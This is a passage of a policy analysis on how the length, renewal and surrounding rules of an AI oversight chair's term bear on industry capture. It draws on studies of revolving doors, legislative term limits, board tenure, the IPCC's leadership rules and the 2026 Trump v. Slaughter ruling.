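Most routes to capture at an AI oversight body would stay open when the chair changes, much as Microsoft kept sponsoring the Council presidency when it passed from one government to the next. Rotation ends the outgoing chair's personal dealings with the companies, but the body still depends on developers for access and data, perhaps more so while the new chair is learning. Short terms also put more former chairs on the job market and give whoever appoints the chair more chances to pick a friendly one.

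### How companies influence AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked which channels the industry was using to influence American policy. The table shows how many interviews each one came up in. Its last column is a judgement about what a new chair would change, which the interviews did not cover.

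| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What a new chair would change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Priorities, though the chair inherits the existing tests |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists have to get to know the chair again |
| Funding and steering academic research | 10 | Nothing |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 | Nothing, or the body depends on companies more at first |
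| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 | Depends on the person |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Nothing |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies lose what they spent on the last chair |
| Swamping officials with information | 1 | A newcomer takes longer to sort through it |

The counts show which channels experts had in mind, not how much influence each one gave the industry. The sample was small and not random, and most of those interviewed did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Most of them worried about weak rules or none.

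Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, and it is also where a chair has the most power. They described companies publishing their own safety practices, which then became the starting point for regulation, and choosing the measures others used to judge harm. A new chair can change an institute's priorities, but if its standard tests were developed from the developers' frameworks, a chair who keeps those tests also keeps the developers' view of which dangers count.

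None of the experts thought that companies were trying to capture AI policy through the design of institutions, which would include a rule on the chair's term. But the US institute was only then getting its first director, so there was little to capture. More recent research looks at other ways companies can make their case. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) is about the evidence that public comments bring to regulators. Companies can use hearings and public comments without going through an oversight body's chair.

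### Information

Changing the chair gives the body no new right to information. The experts' examples of withheld information included OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. One expert described companies "stonewalling or slow-walking" when officials asked questions.

A change of chair could even reduce what the body gets to see, because access partly depends on what people remember. Suppose a developer once let an institute test a model with its safeguards switched off. The chair who negotiated the test knows the developer allowed it, but if nobody wrote the agreement down, the developer can tell the next chair that it never allows such tests. A record of every request and refusal, like the one Transluce plans to publish about its work at OpenAI, would protect the next chair from this.

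Newcomers are also at a disadvantage in technical arguments, which a chair in their fifth year has at least heard before. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the … technical weeds", where they have far more data than officials do.

American state legislatures offer some evidence on newcomers, since many limit how long members can serve. Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms?*, used a survey of state agency heads to compare states with and without such limits. Legislators and agencies had about as much contact in both, but significantly less of that contact was to seek information in the states with limits. One possible explanation is that newcomers don't know what to ask.

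Some writers see this dependence as a reason not to have a central AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies often shape rules in their favour without any corruption, and that large technology firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage instead of asking for new barriers against competitors. But private overseers need information from developers too. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought AI auditors and standards bodies could be captured in much the same way as government agencies.

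### Later jobs

Over 20 years, ten-year terms produce two former chairs and two-year terms produce ten. A chair with a two-year term also spends half of it in the final year, presumably thinking about the next job, compared with a tenth of a ten-year term. Few employers hire people with a chair's skills, and the best-paying ones are mostly the companies that the body oversees.

Experts in the 2024 interviews disagreed about how much the revolving door already mattered in AI. One compared the industry to nuclear energy in the 1950s because there were few credible leaders who were independent of the companies and would not seek jobs there after leaving government.

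Whether the prospect of a future job makes an official lenient depends on what the employer wants. An employer who wants contacts may reward an official for being friendly, but one who wants expertise has reason to hire someone who has shown it by being tough. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested both possibilities on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

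Lawyers who left the SEC for firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher enforcers while they were there. Damages were 28% higher in the cases of lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work than in those of lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount. The first group was also more likely to have referred cases for criminal proceedings and to have charged the company's chief executive. Enforcement was weaker, though only on some measures, among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, where contacts should be most useful. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms did no better or worse than the rest, which is mildly reassuring for a body that hires from developers.

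The study could not cover cases the SEC never brought, and it left out the agency's senior leaders. Michael Smallberg, a critic of the revolving door, told The New York Times that he accepted the findings but doubted any single study could track all the ways the practice might affect the SEC. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) also calls the research on the agency's staff inconclusive.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) offers a less comforting result, with good evidence that officials think about their next job long before they leave. US federal employees above a certain salary may not contact their former agency on official business for a year after leaving. In 35 agencies, an unusual number of staff earned just below that salary. About 31% of the staff in those agencies seemed to be holding down their pay to escape the rule, giving up an average of $11,000.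 The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

Agencies where staff did this also imposed 51% fewer paperwork rules than others, and their rules were cheaper to follow. This pattern is consistent with capture, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues note that these agencies differ from others in many ways. They take no position on whether the lighter rules harmed the public.

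These results can both be right, since winning a case in court puts a lawyer's skill on public record, while a decision not to write a rule leaves little trace. An AI institute's chair does both kinds of work. A report that exposes a serious flaw in a model may impress a future employer, even the developer that built it. A chair who decides not to look for the flaw gains no such credit but avoids offending anyone. The prospect of a job might therefore lead a chair to be strict in the tests the institute runs but to avoid tests that could offend a future employer.

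### What cooling-off rules change

De Chiara and Schwarz's model suggests that the promise of a job can remain a route to capture however often the chair changes. A cooling-off period should make that promise less valuable, but the evidence from electricity regulation is modest. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared American states before and after they restricted the jobs that former officials could take. Industrial electricity prices were 5% to 9% lower in each of the first four years, and then the effect disappeared. Prices for households and shops did not clearly change.

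Law and Long suggest that the companies eventually had to pass on their costs, or that they found other ways to influence commissioners, such as political donations. They also note that large industrial customers could still hire former regulators, so the laws may have helped one interest group against another.

The laws seem to have made commissioners leave sooner. Commissioners barred from later working on their old cases served about 3.2 years less than others, when the average was 6.6 years, and were about 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. One possible reason is that every extra year in office adds to the cases a commissioner can't work on afterwards. The sample had only 97 people, but if a body combines rotation with a strict limit on later jobs, its chairs could leave well before their planned terms end.

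Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that abolishing the one-year federal rule would increase recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. If that's right, the rule reduces leniency slightly and deters very few recruits. But the estimate comes from a model of the whole federal workforce, and most federal workers could work in many industries. A ban on working for any major AI developer would cover a much larger share of the jobs an AI evaluator might want.

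The employer also matters less than the former chair's role there. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues for restrictions that vary with the agency an official leaves and the role they take. For a former institute chair, this could mean a long ban on lobbying the institute and a shorter one on technical safety work.

Turnover has some of the same effect as a cooling-off period, because contacts lose value when they leave their posts. *The contingent value of connections* (Strickland, 2023) studied former state legislators who had become lobbyists, using registers from five periods between 1949 and 2009. They had more clients than other lobbyists, but this advantage grew more slowly in states where more of their former colleagues were leaving.

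This is one of the better arguments for rotation, but it only partly applies to an AI institute. A former chair's most useful contacts may be the testers they hired, who will still work at the institute under the next chair.

### Staff and lobbyists

In the early 1990s, 21 American states adopted term limits for their legislators. The limits, usually eight years, were still in force in 15 of those states when *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviewed the research. Some chambers had almost complete turnover, and newcomers once made up 84% of Michigan's upper house.

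Most of the evidence suggests that power moved to people whom the limits did not cover. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. In states with term limits, governors and the bureaucracy had gained influence over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs had lost it. *On the Outside Looking In* reports similar views of governors and state agencies from lobbyists in five of those states. The evidence that the legislatures' own staff gained influence is weaker. *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, an earlier book by Carey, Niemi and Powell, lists them only as possible beneficiaries.

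The Cato Institute's *Assessing the Term Limits Experiment* concludes, by contrast, that term limits did not strengthen state bureaucracies, legislative staff or interest groups. The institute favours term limits, which is a reason for caution, but the surveys that found the opposite aren't conclusive either, because they record respondents' impressions of who had power.

Rotation could either strengthen or weaken lobbyists' influence. Newcomers know less, so they might rely more on lobbyists for information, but they also have no old friends among them. Strickland and Crosson (2022), in *K Street on main*, tested these predictions by measuring how often different clients shared the same lobbyist. Shared lobbyists tend to sell access to politicians they know, which a policy expert can't offer. In an extract from Alaska's register for 2000, for example, only three of the 190 possible pairs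 among 20 clients had a lobbyist in common.

Across all the states and 28 years, clients shared lobbyists less both where turnover was higher and in states with term limits. Well-connected lobbyists therefore seem to have lost business. The industries they worked for may still have kept their influence, because a company can send its own experts to explain a bill to a legislator who has never seen one like it, and AI developers have plenty of such experts.

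An AI oversight body with a short-term chair would probably also rely more on its permanent staff, giving them influence like that of the FDIC's case managers, who stayed while the lead examiners rotated. This may protect against capture, since experienced testers can resist a chair who wants to soften a result. But staff, too, have friends at the developers and get job offers from them, and limiting the chair's term does nothing about either.

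Term limits also did not change what kind of person held office. Carey and colleagues found practically no difference in legislators' backgrounds or political views, and Niemi and Rulison add that the replacements were just as interested in long political careers. Legislators who reached the limit often moved to the other chamber, a party office or a job on the legislature's staff. AI oversight is a small field and could work in a similar way. Paul Christiano's career suggests that it already does, since he has held posts at OpenAI, Anthropic's trust and the US centre. If the problem is a shared outlook, replacing the chair with someone from the same circle will not fix it.

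### Appointments and money

A company that can't win over a chair may try to influence whoever chooses the next one. Van Orden (*Power Play*, 2023) studied this route using a change in American law. Until 2005, a federal act stopped electricity companies from giving company money to political campaigns. After Congress repealed it, companies in 30 states could donate directly, while the other 20 states still had their own bans.

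After the repeal, commissions in the 30 states let the companies earn a return on shareholders' investment 0.4 percentage points higher than commissions in the other 20 did. The difference was worth about $4 million a year to each company, while the companies' political donations rose by only $46,000 a year. Both donations and allowed returns were higher where the legislature helped choose the commissioners, which suggests control of appointments was part of the reason.

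Van Orden acknowledges that other researchers found no such benefit for insurance companies when states relaxed their donation rules. The study compares who makes appointments and does not examine how often they make them. Politicians can also pressure a regulator through its budget, without waiting for a vacancy.

Still, more frequent vacancies could make capture easier. Suppose a government stays in power for four years, chairs always serve full terms, and those terms end at random points in the government's life. With ten-year terms, the government will have a chair it chose for 20% of its time in office, on average. This rises to 40% with five-year terms and 75% with two-year terms. A company with influence over the government would gain influence over the chair at the same pace.

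Politicians can also use a term limit to get rid of a regulator or advocate who stands in an industry's way. Van Orden describes how this happened in Florida, where a public office represents consumers when electricity companies ask for higher prices. The state legislature, whose members had received millions of dollars from the companies, capped how long the head of the office could serve and required a new nomination. A former business lobbyist got the post and then helped settle the largest price increase in the history of Florida Power & Light.

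The cap was harmful because the people who controlled the next appointment depended on the industry for money. A supporter of rotation could still have defended the cap on principle, since the office's head had been there for years.

In AI, the appointing authority is usually a government that also wants the industry to grow. The US centre has drawn closer to the White House during a long vacancy, which shows that a government can gain influence without appointing anyone. Companies can also fund the body directly. An expert told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding, or need an outside party to pay for them, and that companies can fill the gap. A new chair who finds that a developer pays for some of the technical staff must either keep the money or lose the people.

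### Is a captured body cheaper to correct?

Supporters of rotation can accept most of this and still defend the rule. They can say they never meant it to work alone, and that audit partners who rotate also face inspections, lawsuits and limits on working for their clients. It would be unfair to reject a rule about the chair because it doesn't prevent capture through the budget.

Supporters of rotation can also argue that it makes a captured body easier to correct. Dismissing a chair for being too close to a company normally takes proof, and Kwak concedes that a shared outlook is nearly impossible to prove. A minister who acts on suspicion alone will look like a politician punishing an independent regulator. A fixed end date avoids this problem because nobody has to accuse the chair of anything. If a chair is captured at a random point in a five-year term, the body waits two and a half years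 on average for a new one. Without a term limit, it may have to wait until the chair chooses to leave.

The new chair could then reverse any decision the old one controlled, such as which models the institute tests first and which findings it publishes. This advantage is largest when a company has won over the chair but not the staff or the appointing authority.

This argument depends, though, on the appointing authority wanting a more independent chair. If the authority is under the industry's influence, as Florida's legislature seems to have been, a fixed end date makes it just as easy to replace a strict chair with a lenient one without giving a reason.

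## How long should terms be, and what should surround them?

A single, non-renewable term of five to eight years is a reasonable starting point for the head of an AI institute, provided that the appointing authority names a successor before the term ends. The evidence against very short terms is stronger than the evidence for any exact length. The rules around the term may matter as much as its length, because a government that can dismiss the head at will or leave the post empty can undo the benefit of a good term length.

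| Choice | Reasonable starting point | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five to eight years for a chair from outside | Some evidence against very short terms; the exact number is a judgement |
| Renewal | None | Italian audit firms were strictest when clients could not reappoint them |
| Staggering | Terms end at even intervals | Arithmetic |
| Handover | The successor works beside the outgoing chair for some months | American audit hours and interviews with partners |
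| Return to the post | Not allowed, or only after a long break | Chinese audit partners who returned were more lenient |
| Later jobs | Limits that depend on the new role | Modest, mixed evidence from American regulators |
| Dismissal | Only for listed reasons, where the law allows it | Mostly judgement |
| Vacancies | A named deputy steps in at once, with a deadline for the permanent choice | Judgement, informed by the long vacancy at the US centre |

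Nobody has tested these rules together, and some of them conflict. For example, strict limits on later jobs seem to have made American electricity commissioners leave about three years sooner, and every early departure gives the government another seat to fill.

### How many seats can one government fill?

Suppose a board has n seats with L-year terms that end at even intervals. A seat comes up every L/n years, so an appointing authority in power for A years makes about nA/L appointments. This count includes renewals, because an authority that can renew a friendly member controls that seat as much as one that picks a newcomer. The table applies the formula to a five-seat board, where three seats make a majority.

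| Term | Seats filled in four years | Seats filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | All 5 |
| 7 years | Usually 3, sometimes 2 | All 5 |
| 10 years | 2 | 4 |
| 14 years | 1 or 2 | Usually 3, sometimes 2 |

Short terms limit how familiar members can become with the companies, but they also give one government control of the board sooner. Ten years is the shortest term that always prevents a four-year government from gaining a majority. In the model of a chair's learning and familiarity, terms of about six years did best, but the loss at ten years was small. Even 14-year terms usually fail to prevent a majority when a government lasts eight years.

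The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has seven-year terms, as in the second row. It typically has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. This custom gives some protection that the formula leaves out, because a president who fills three seats may have to give one to a member of the other party.

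The formula also assumes that members stay for their full terms. If members with ten-year terms leave after six years on average, a four-year government fills about 3.3 seats instead of 2, which is usually a majority. A long term therefore protects a board only if the pay, the work and the rules on later jobs make members willing to finish it.

A replacement should serve only the rest of the departed member's term. If each replacement starts a full term, the end dates drift and may bunch together, and one government could then fill several seats in the same year.

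### A chair who already knows the work

A board's chair can serve a short term without being a novice. Suppose members serve five years, one joins each January, and each chair must have three years' experience and two years left. Ana serves three years as an ordinary member, chairs the board in her fourth and fifth years, and then leaves. Ben, who joined a year after her, can't succeed her because he has only one year left. Chloe, who joined two years after Ana, has served three years and has two left, so she takes over.

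In the earlier model of a chair's term, an outsider who chairs for two years averages 0.52. Someone who has already served three years as an ordinary member averages 0.78, after allowing for the harm from greater familiarity. The comparison assumes that ordinary members learn the job, and grow familiar with the companies, as fast as a chair does. Part-time members probably do both more slowly.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Chloe took part in the decisions that someone taking a fresh look would re-examine. She was also the only candidate, as everyone could see on the day she joined. Knowing the next chair in advance makes shadowing easy, but it gives companies three years to befriend that person and lets the government choose a chair by choosing who joins in the right year. With ten-year terms, two or three members would usually have enough experience and time left to serve as chair, although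 some might already have done so. The members could elect one of them, and a company would have to guess whom to court.

### State institutes and the power to dismiss

A US Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made it much harder to protect the head of a public body from dismissal.

The law had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump removed two, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that dozens of agencies had relied on. For those agencies, the seat-filling formula may no longer matter much, since a new president could dismiss every member on the first day, however long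 the terms are.

The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted three activities as executive power: issuing binding rules for companies, judging cases inside the agency and suing in federal court.

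The Court treated the central bank differently on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor with a 14-year term, over alleged mortgage fraud. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the justices voted 5–4 to leave Cook in office while the case continues, on the narrow ground that the administration had not given her a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". An AI institute founded in 2023 could hardly claim such a tradition.

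An institute's director might still qualify for protection as an "inferior officer", someone who works under a department head. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain officials appointed by department heads. It did not decide in *Slaughter* whether those decisions still stand.

The ruling may therefore mean that the more power an institute has, the harder it is for Congress to protect its head from removal. A centre that tests models by agreement and publishes the results does little that resembles enforcing the law against a company, so Congress would have a better chance of protecting the centre's director than a regulator who can keep a model off the market. No court has yet applied *Slaughter* to an AI body, so this is a prediction.

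Congress is considering bodies of both kinds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the Court's reasoning, the president could probably remove the heads of these regulators at will, whatever term the bills gave them.

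The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a milder draft from June 2026, would write the existing US centre into law. FedScoop reports that it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times what the centre now receives. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

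Later that month, the House Science Committee (2026) published bill text that gives the secretary three months after the law takes effect to appoint a director with suitable experience. The subsection on the director sets no term or grounds for dismissal, and the deadline covers only the first appointment. If that director resigned after a year, the subsection would not stop the secretary from leaving the post empty, as it has been at the centre since July.

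A deadline for appointing a director needs a consequence, because a government can gain from leaving the post vacant. At present, an administration that delays keeps an acting director who has little job security. If the secretary missed the deadline, the choice could, for example, pass to a panel of senior scientists, or the deputy could take the post for a full term. Nobody has tested such a rule in an AI oversight body.

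The Congressional Research Service lists some protections that Congress can still use: requiring Senate approval of nominees, a quorum before a board acts, or more than a simple majority for decisions. These rules can slow a body down or stop it altogether. A president who may dismiss members could also shut a board down by dismissing enough of them to leave it without a quorum.

Rules about findings may be safer than rules about the director. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedures for agencies' work. Congress could require the centre to publish each assessment within a fixed time, with a classified annex if necessary, and to record any objections from its testers. A president could still replace the director, but the new director would find it harder to suppress a result.

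A fixed term still has some value even where the president can dismiss the head at any time, because it prevents entrenchment and gives a successor a date to prepare for. Dismissing someone in the second year of a six-year term also raises questions that ending an open-ended appointment does not, although this did not protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal.

The ruling applies only to the United States. Britain could appoint the AI Security Institute's chair for one long term, with listed grounds for dismissal, instead of the short renewable terms it has used so far.

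### Expert panels and the assessment cycle

Tying the chair's term to a major report suits expert panels better than setting a fixed number of years. The chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, normally serves for one assessment, the large report that the panel produces every several years.

The rule came from a 2010 review, after critics had found errors in the latest assessment. The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to examine how the panel worked. The reviewers thought the existing limit of two six-year terms was too long. They recommended that the chair and the working groups' co-chairs serve for only one assessment, to keep "a variety of perspectives and fresh approach to each assessment". They did not show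 that chairs produce worse reports in a second term.

The IPCC accepted the limit but applied it only to later elections, so Pachauri could continue. He had become chair in April 2002 and left in February 2015, eight months before his second term was due to end, according to Insurance Journal (2015). Exempting him made the reform easier to adopt, because nobody had to vote on whether he should go, but it also delayed the benefit by several years. The same reforms introduced a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee, so later improvements in the panel's reports would not show that the term limit worked.

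The current rules, as the IPCC (2023) sets them out, deal with most of the choices in the table above:

- The term is long enough to prepare an assessment and lasts about a year after governments accept it.
- The outgoing chair stays until the end of the meeting that elects a successor, so a normal handover leaves no gap.
- If the chair leaves early, a vice-chair takes over until the next meeting elects someone for the rest of the term.
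- Someone who has filled such a gap for less than two years may stand for a full term.
- Governments can allow a chair one more term in an individual case.

The last of these could weaken the limit if governments used it routinely. But they would have to decide openly to make an exception, which is harder than letting a renewal go through unnoticed.

The limit applies to each office separately. Jim Skea, who became IPCC chair in 2023, had just co-chaired the working group on reducing emissions, according to the Helmholtz Climate Initiative's *New leadership for the IPCC*, so the panel had the advantage of a chair who already knew the work. But IISD reports that elections come only about once every seven years, so someone who moves between offices can spend about 14 years among the panel's leaders. A panel that wants fresh thinking should also limit total years in leadership.

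The IPCC also elects its whole leadership at one meeting instead of staggering the elections. Ordinary members of the leadership may serve a second term in the same office, which preserves some experience. The UN's AI panel could do the same when its first terms end in 2029.

The useful part of the IPCC's rule is that chairs change between reports, so nobody takes over halfway through one. But an AI panel can't simply copy the IPCC's timetable. Full editions of the international AI safety report have come out about a year apart, and a chair who left after one edition would have little time to learn the job. A term of four or five annual editions would give the chair more time and still keep handovers between reports. The exact number is a matter of judgement, and it matters less for an advisory panel than for an institute whose head decides what gets tested.

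### Company committees and the nine-year limit

Britain's limit for company chairs could also apply to the chair of a safety committee. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code of 2018, the chair of a listed company should leave within nine years of first joining the board, according to JD Supra's *New UK Corporate Governance Code published by FRC*. A director who becomes chair after three years on the board therefore has six left. Unlike the IPCC's rule, this limit stops people from extending their influence by changing posts.

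The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes the code, softened an earlier draft that would have affected 19 chairs of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, according to Board Agenda (2018). A company can keep a chair beyond nine years "for a limited time", particularly one promoted from within the board, if it explains why. More generally, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* lets companies depart from its provisions if they disclose and explain the departure and say when they will comply.

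Critics say companies are afraid to use this freedom. The law firm Edwin Coe points to Marks and Spencer, which extended its chair's tenure while recovering from a costly cyber attack, and British American Tobacco, which needed more time to find a successor. Edwin Coe argues that the limit has become too rigid and that independence depends on more than time served. In March 2026 the FRC (2026) issued guidance to reassure investors that a well-reasoned departure from the code is not a governance failure.

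Edwin Coe also cites a fall in the typical time that a chair and a chief executive serve together, from 4.5 years before 2015 to 2.1 years after 2016. The firm blames the nine-year limit, but the later period began before the 2018 code, and chief executives were also changing more often. A shorter overlap isn't necessarily bad, because a safety committee's chair who has worked with a chief executive for only two years may find it easier to refuse that executive's requests.

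Better evidence on tenure comes from *Zombie board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018), which studied 2,222 American companies from 1998 to 2010. It compared the average tenure of each company's outside directors with the company's Tobin's Q, which is roughly its market value divided by the value of its assets. Q was highest when average tenure was about ten years.

The differences were small. When average service rose from five years to seven, predicted Q rose from 1.697 to 1.720, or about 1.3%. A drop from 13 years to 11 raised it by about half as much. Compared with companies whose directors averaged 8 to 11 years, those with shorter averages were worth roughly 2% less and those with longer averages roughly 5% less.

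A struggling company may fail to attract new directors, so poor results could cause long tenure rather than the reverse. Huang and Hilary therefore examined how share prices moved when 151 outside directors died suddenly. Over three days, shares rose an average of 1% if the death moved the board's average service closer to ten years and fell 1.4% if it moved the average further away. This makes reverse causation less likely, although share prices reflect what investors expected, not how well the board later performed.

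If all directors serve for L years and leave at even intervals, sitting directors have served L/2 years on average. An average of ten years therefore implies terms of about 20 years rather than a ten-year limit. A strict nine-year limit implies an average of only 4.5 years, so on this evidence it is too short to maximise a company's value.

But a safety committee exists partly to stop the company from doing things that would make money. The study's results on financial reporting are more relevant, since checking the accounts is a form of oversight. The quality of the accounts also rose with the board's average service up to a point, then fell. Huang and Hilary looked separately at deaths of board chairs and committee chairs, but the results were inconclusive, so the study can't show how long one person should lead a committee.

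Two of its other results suggest opposite term lengths for AI developers' boards. Long service did more harm where the chief executive was powerful, for example as the company's founder, and short service did more harm where outsiders found the company hard to analyse. Several leading AI developers have both a founder in charge and technology that outsiders struggle to assess. A mix of long-serving and new members might help, since long average service did less harm on boards where directors' length of service varied more.

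OpenAI has used much faster rotation for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that reviews evidence of dangerous abilities and advises the company's leaders. Caputo (2024) reported in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the group's membership rotated every year, which left little room for institutional memory. The company's leadership appointed the members, and the published framework did not protect them from removal. Under those conditions, yearly rotation probably strengthens the chief executive more than it strengthens oversight, because a one-year term in the seat-filling formula lets whoever makes the appointments choose the whole group within 12 months.

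Caputo proposed that the board approve the group's members, that the members be protected from removal, and that their budget not depend on the company's growth. The proposal was modeled on the Federal Reserve and the FTC. The FTC has since lost its protection, but *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over public officials and does not prevent a company from protecting its own safety staff. An American AI developer can therefore promise its safety committee job security that Congress may be unable to give a regulator. That promise is weaker if the company can rewrite it, so the protection should be in a document that management can't change alone.

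### The proposed standards body

A body that is neither a government agency nor part of a developer might combine some of these protections. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and the SEC oversees.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests that developers at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before entering the US market. Industry would provide most of the oversight body's funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis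 wanted the body running before the end of the year.

The proposal doesn't cover how long board members would serve, who would choose or remove the chair, or what jobs they could take afterwards. These omissions matter more than they would in a publicly funded body, because the companies that pay for the tests also employ many of the people qualified to run them. If developers also had a say in renewing the chair's term, the chair would be in much the same position as an Italian audit firm seeking reappointment for another three years.

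Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts this plan with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. The head of that agency would hold the kind of power that *Slaughter* puts under the president's control. The leaders of a private standards body might keep their protection from removal, since the president would not appoint them. Courts could rule otherwise once the body's tests became a legal condition of selling a model.

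Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call the FINRA model a reasonable choice but think its success depends on details nobody has settled.

A board can lose its balance through "composition drift", when members' interests change after appointment. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. If an AI oversight board had the same rule, a professor in a public seat might start advising a developer, and the board would still look balanced on paper. Fixed terms bring a new check for conflicts only when a seat changes hands. Yearly conflict-of-interest declarations, with removal for a serious undisclosed conflict, would catch the problem sooner and let the board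 keep its other experienced members.

Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit both money and access to their models in a single multi-year agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. Their article has no rule on tenure, but these agreements should not expire in the year the chair changes, when the developer would negotiate with a newcomer. If chairs serve six years, a three-year agreement that starts in a chair's second year would come up for renewal in the fifth, when the chair knows the developer well and has less to gain from pleasing it.

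They would also divide the body's work. Neutral funding would cover deciding what counts as safe, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. Each chair would then control less, so a bad choice of chair would do less damage.

They also want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers, not a stop on the way to a job at a developer. That would help chairs find their next job, a problem every fixed term creates. Audit partners have other clients to move to, and a guaranteed post at a university, a national laboratory or another part of the civil service would give a departing chair a similar option. The guarantee should exist before the term begins, since a chair who has to ask for it near the end would depend on whoever can grant it.
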